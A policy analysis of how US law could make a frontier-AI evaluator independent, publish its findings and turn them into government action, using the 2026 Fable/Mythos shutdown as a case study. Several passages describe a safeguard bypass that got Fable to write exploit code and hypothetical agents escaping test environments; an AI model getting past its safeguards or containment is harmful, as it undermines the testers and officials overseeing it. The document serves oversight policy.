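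Congress could also put an evaluator in its own branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and the president can't fire them. A congressional evaluator could test models and publish the results, which seems to fit the exception for investigative work. It couldn't regulate or order a company to withdraw a model, and companies might refuse to share weights without a subpoena. It would also depend on the members of Congress who control its budget. The *Slaughter* majority criticized independent agencies on similar grounds, writing that freedom from the president often means more obedience to Congress.

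### How the bills compare

Neither main House bill offers protections close to those Congress gave the NTSB. The entries for H.R. 9363 describe the text as first posted.

| Protection | NTSB | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the leader | President, with Senate consent | Commerce secretary, through NIST's head | Commerce secretary |
| Fixed term | Five years | None | None |
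| Limit on removal | In the statute, but a court refused to enforce it | None | None |
| Budget | Own request, sent directly to Congress | $20 million a year authorized, through Commerce | No amount |
| Separation from regulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing its own findings | Routine | Optional | No duty to test models |
| End date | None | After five years | None |

H.R. 9363 does give the director a useful way to bypass the commerce secretary. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, and to the White House science office, and would have a place in any White House process on AI policy. A secretary who disliked a finding couldn't easily keep it from the rest of the administration.

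But everyone on that route works for the same president. The secretary would send Congress a yearly report on the center's budget, its goals and broad trends in AI, but the report would not have to include individual test results. Adding two congressional committees to the list of direct recipients would take one sentence. An administration might resist, since presidents of both parties have objected to laws that let officials report to Congress without review. Such a rule would at least make a missing report noticeable.

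The five-year limit could also discourage the center from publishing embarrassing results about popular models. In the center's fourth year, the director would need support from Congress, and probably from the companies that lobby it, to keep the center open. An end date does force Congress to review whether the center works, but a required fifth-year review would do the same without closing the center if members are too busy to act. The NTSB, for example, stays open when Congress is late in renewing its funding authorization.

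The U.S. House of Representatives text also allows, but does not require, the secretary to study whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or a new one within Commerce. The secretary would thus be advising Congress on whether to keep the center, with no instruction to consider moving it to the Energy Department or making it independent.

The FRONTIER Act specifies even less about its main office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the under secretary, with no qualifications, term or deadline for filling the post. The commerce secretary could leave the post empty while the 180-day deadlines for regulations ran out, or give the title to a loyal aide with no technical background.

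The under secretary would also set the standards for frameworks, license IVOs and read the incident reports. Suppose a licensed IVO approved a model that later helped someone attack a power grid. The under secretary would have to investigate whether his or her own decision to license that IVO was a mistake. Congress separated the NTSB from the FAA's parent department to avoid this kind of conflict. For AI, Congress could assign investigations of serious incidents to CAISI or an outside panel and leave rulemaking to the under secretary.

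The NTSB's separate budget request, direct reporting to Congress and separation from the regulator are probably the protections that survive *Slaughter* best, because they don't restrict whom the president may fire. They are weaker than job security, since a president can replace a stubborn director with a compliant one. But if the law requires a report on a set date, the replacement still has to publish one, and outsiders can compare it with earlier reports.

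### What secrecy protects

A detailed account of a hacking test can show attackers which tools and prompts drew the best performance from a model. If it names an unfixed flaw, attackers also learn where to look. Publishing biology questions with correct answers would be worse.

Companies have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. A report on an unreleased model may reveal to rivals what the developer has achieved and roughly when the model will launch. It may also describe monitoring systems in enough detail to help someone evade them. A company that expects bad press on launch day may offer CAISI less access next time.

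Most of these concerns justify withholding only part of a report. Attackers gain little from learning that a model failed a safeguard test if they don't learn how. Many trade secrets about a model lose value once it is on sale. The risk to cooperation is harder to measure, but Britain provides some evidence. Like CAISI, UK AISI relies on voluntary access, and it publishes results about named American models. Anthropic withheld one model from it in 2026 but provided a later one. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their leading models credited UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and mentioned none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some too, but the public has no way to know.

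Not all of the secrecy around CAISI has protected dangerous information. In May, the White House had CAISI delete its announcement of agreements with three companies. Gold's sources said this was because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order.

### Who would use published results?

Outside researchers would use the findings to look for errors in the tests, but other readers would act on them. A hospital choosing between two AI agents would want to know if one is much easier to hijack. State officials could compare a developer's incident reports with what federal testers found in the same model. Members of Congress can get private briefings, but a member who learns something alarming in a classified briefing can't use it to persuade voters and may not be able to discuss it with most staff.

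Publishing findings also rewards careful companies. A developer that spends an extra $50 million on safeguards gets no commercial benefit from a good result that customers never see. And if findings are secret, officials could stay quiet about a serious fault in return for the company's help on something else, and nobody else would find out.

Public trust is a less certain benefit of publishing findings. A frank report can frighten people about a model whose risks are under control, or reassure them about one that testers examined for only a week. Still, people have little reason to trust an evaluator whose results they never see.

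### Publishing part of a finding

Federal law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, which may contain a crew's last words, but the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI evaluator could similarly keep an agent's full logs private and publish an account of the steps that mattered, leaving out any working attack code.

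Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Congress could require an evaluator to release its main results within 30 days of a model's launch, and the technical details once the developer has fixed the flaws or a final deadline has passed. Without that deadline, the details might not come out until the developer had replaced the model. Models that only employees use have no launch date, so the 30 days could start when the test ends, and the evaluator could leave out the company's name if publishing it would reveal a trade secret.

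Agencies often send Congress an unclassified report with a classified annex. The public part could say only that officials found "no unacceptable risks" and leave everything else to the annex. A law could prevent this by listing what every summary must contain, such as the version tested, the number of attempts, the computing budget and whether the safeguards were on. A useful summary would tell a bank a good deal without revealing much to an attacker. It might read: "With its hacking safeguards off, the model took over our hardest test network in 9 of 12 attempts, at a cost of up to $200 each. We found two ways around the safeguards, and the developer fixed one before release."

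Who writes the summary also matters. If the testers write it and their superiors may add a dissent but not edit the text, readers can see where the two disagree. H.R. 9363 lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation at all. Congress could change "may" to "shall" and allow the director to withhold an evaluation only with a written justification to Congress.

### Outside reviewers with clearances

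When a test has to stay secret, people with security clearances can review it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October proposal for strengthening Executive Order 14409, recommends such a review for the NSA's classified benchmark. Under the order, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it. The proposal argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch a mistake.

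It would have the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for a government sponsor. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. These centers already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

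The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable. The added time may be harder to manage than the Federation suggests, because the order limits government review to 30 days. The assessors could save some time by checking the benchmark in advance and reviewing only a sample of the results.

The centers' dependence on their sponsors is a bigger weakness. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a center that found the NSA's benchmark faulty would be criticizing the department that pays for much of its work. The centers would be independent of OpenAI but much less independent of the NSA. Congress could reduce the problem by having the Government Accountability Office choose and pay the reviewers for an occasional check.

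Review by people with security clearances also does little for the states. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for some state officials, so a few people in Sacramento or Albany could probably read a classified finding. But they couldn't cite it at a public hearing or use it to justify a new rule.

The federation also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. The order gives no public criteria, so a regional water company can't tell whether it qualifies, or whether a larger utility got access through political connections. NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then base the criteria on what an organization does. They might cover which essential service it runs, how fast it can fix flaws and whether it can keep the model secure. Publishing them would reveal nothing about any model's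 abilities, so the usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply.

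## How would a finding lead to a government decision?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced a company to take frontier models off the market. No law set out a procedure for this, so the department used export controls, which normally govern the transfer of goods and technical knowledge to foreigners. The FRONTIER Act would create a procedure, with deadlines and a hearing, but the commerce secretary would still have considerable discretion to act without expert advice or to ignore it.

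### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

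At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license for any foreign person to use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

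Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

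It is doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access. The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by training on their answers, as Anthropic itself has complained. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules let companies share compiled software with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on the question.

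The public evidence was thin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. Anthropic later gave the vulnerability from the Amazon report to eight other models, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all eight wrote the same exploit code. If those tests were sound, the technique added almost no risk. Officials could still have worried that someone who got past the safeguards within three days of launch would soon get further.

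Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the evaluation. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and didn't need to. CAISI has published no report on Fable. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", though some of the testing may have come after the letter. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had apparently prompted the shutdown.

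On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted American organizations use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls altogether on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). As Spencer Fane notes, Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or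 appeal.

Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic, whose models Trump had ordered agencies to stop using in February. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who couldn't tell whether the letter was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Others thought a company that advertised its model as dangerous should have expected this. Without a written finding, outsiders had no good way to decide between these explanations.

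Four House members asked for the missing information on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know who had tested the models, whether rival models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the controls. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. It would require the secretary to address several of these questions before or soon after restricting a model.

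### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The text from the US House of Representatives defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, a risk that exists now can apparently qualify even if the disaster is years away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

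An order can be narrow. For instance, the secretary could block only a model's help with hacking until the developer installs a better filter. Unless the secretary says otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

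The secretary has to start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A final order requires a full written finding.

Suppose an IVO, one of the licensed private verifiers, concludes on March 1 that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill gives the secretary no deadline for responding, so the March 6 response date in this timeline is a guess. Suppose also that each side then uses all the time it has.

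| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 4 | Last day for the IVO to refer the matter to the secretary |
| March 6 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| March 9 | Last day to send four congressional committees the order and its preliminary basis |
| March 16 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| April 15 | Last day for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
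| April 20 | The provisional order expires; the secretary replaces it with a final order, which the developer can challenge in court |
| July 19 | The final order expires unless the secretary renews it on a fresh finding |

The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each. But the order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. A developer can ask the secretary to lift the order at any time, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. For a problem like a faulty filter, this would usually be faster than the hearing.

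Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims, so a developer could lose its main product for 45 days without any court examining the evidence. The Fable shutdown would have fit within that period. At the hearing, the secretary or someone the secretary chooses would decide whether the secretary's own order had adequate evidence behind it. The developer would, however, see all the information the secretary relied on. After a final order, the federal district court in Washington could overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the lawsuit.

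### Where the experts come in

The bill requires a technical assessment only if the secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding". In that case, the department must apply those methods before issuing a final order and include the result with the finding. A provisional order doesn't need an assessment. The bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any methods, and a secretary who publishes none never has to produce an assessment. However, a developer could argue that NIST's testing guidance counts as published methods, since NIST is part of the department.

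The secretary must also consult the under secretary for AI security, who can't block an order. Leaving the decision to the secretary is defensible, because someone has to take responsibility in an emergency. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to record the under secretary's advice or send it to Congress. If the under secretary thought the evidence was weak, the committees might approve of an order without knowing that. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to consult CAISI.

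A secretary could also ignore experts who say a model is dangerous. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that nothing obliges the secretary to act on a referral. Only IVOs have to make referrals, and the IVOs would cover roughly five companies. If a smaller developer reported that it had lost control of a model, the under secretary would have to read the report but wouldn't have to pass it on. The secretary's twice-yearly reports to Congress would list the orders issued but not the referrals rejected. But state attorneys general who opt in could receive the IVOs' referrals, so a secretary couldn't count on keeping a rejected referral secret.

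Under the bill, the facts that came out in June probably wouldn't have supported a final order for the Fable shutdown, but they might have been enough for a provisional one. Lutnick would have needed evidence of a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If he had relied on the model's help with a cyber weapon, that help would also have had to be "not publicly available". Anthropic would have answered that eight other models gave the same help. But another clause excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival's AI doesn't count as such a source.

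To keep officials from bypassing it, the bill would also make emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could immediately challenge in court any other restriction imposed on that ground. But Freifeld reported that the June letter cited a different ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could send a similar letter and avoid the bill's hearing, time limits and notice to Congress. A judge might apply the exclusive-means clause despite the stated ground, since it covers actions based "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could settle the matter by extending the clause to any order that takes a widely used model offline for reasons of safety or security.

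Informal pressure is harder to regulate. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the administration is unlikely to sue over a request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary framework, which puts considerable pressure on them to comply.

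### Slower routes

Most findings won't involve an emergency. Suppose four developers report within a year that agents escaped from tests through the same kind of software storage service. The under secretary could amend the minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks so that every large developer must explain how it protects that route. The bill requires a review of these requirements at least once a year, and the under secretary may update them sooner.

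An amendment would follow the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency proposes a rule, collects public comments and answers the important ones. This often takes most of a year, and by then developers may have replaced the models described in the reports. An agency can skip the comments if it has good cause, such as an urgent danger, but courts read that exception narrowly.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. Courts generally expect an agency to show the public the main data behind a rule, but the incident reports would be confidential. The under secretary could address this by having CAISI use the companies' reports to reproduce the escape in its own test environment and publish the result. Rulemakers could then cite that result as evidence.

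The compute threshold would change even more slowly. The under secretary must publish the result of each two-year review with reasons, but can only raise the threshold. A higher threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

Congress would learn most about cases in which the secretary had already acted. It would receive each emergency order within three days, along with any technical assessment. For incidents that led to no order, it would receive only the yearly anonymized summary.

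### Shutting down too soon or too late

A shutdown can do harm even when officials mean well. Companies use these models to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they lost that help in June. If officials can take a model offline on verbal evidence, a company may also fear that criticizing the administration puts its products at risk.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government be required to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends public access to a model, and to send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. The written finding is a good idea, but requiring ongoing harm would make the government act too late on some of the worst risks. If a model gives someone real help with a pathogen, there may be no visible harm for months, and by then turning off the model won't undo the help it gave.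 Paul Christiano, who used to advise CAISI, told Gold there was a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. Anyone who takes that estimate seriously would want the government to be able to act before people are hurt.

Neither side disputes that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Rozenshtein, a law professor who called the June letter "standardless", notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power that same month. Amodei wanted an outside assessment before the government could block a release, and protection against political favoritism.

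The more officials want to restrict, the more proof they should need. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and suspending a model for two weeks would cost its users $5 billion. The suspension is worth it on average only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 5 percentage points. If officials instead block only the model's help with hacking, at a cost of $200 million, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points is enough. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but a narrow order still needs much weaker evidence. The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders but requires the same finding for them as for broad ones.

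Officials could also decide in advance which results call for which response:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A bypass gives users nothing that weaker public models don't already offer | The developer fixes it, with no order |
| A bypass makes many kinds of attack much easier than other public models do | Block hacking help until government testers confirm a fix |
| With its safeguards on, the model gets novices through a difficult step in making a pathogen | Suspend public access to help with biology, or to the whole model if that isn't possible |
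| Agents keep escaping from the developer's test environment | Suspend those tests until someone outside the company has checked the containment |

The real versions would need numbers, including how many attempts the testers make, because a few failures or successes prove little. They would also need a way to judge severity. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for bypasses. It would score how much capability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it.

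By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability and probably on breadth. It might score high on the other two criteria, because it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. If officials averaged the four scores, the bypass would look moderately serious. It makes more sense to treat a low score for added capability as decisive and leave the bypass to the developer, because an easy trick that gives an attacker nothing new is a poor reason to suspend a model. The government should set the threshold for intervening, since the companies have an interest in where it is set.

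Triggers set in advance would help developers too. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish the technical parameters that concern it, so that each developer would know roughly whether its models are likely to raise concern. Rules that apply to every developer would also make it easier to notice when officials treat one company more harshly than another. The June executive order's threshold for hacking ability can't provide these benefits because it is part of a classified process.

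Fixed triggers can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. A trigger should therefore create a presumption in favor of restricting the model but leave the final decision to an official. If a model crossed a published threshold, the secretary would have a week to restrict it or explain to Congress in writing why not. The secretary could also act on other dangers, but would have to say what the published methods had missed.

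The FRONTIER Act would need only small changes for this. Congress could require the secretary to publish methods and triggers within a year of enactment, answer every IVO referral in writing, and attach the under secretary's advice to each order sent to the committees.
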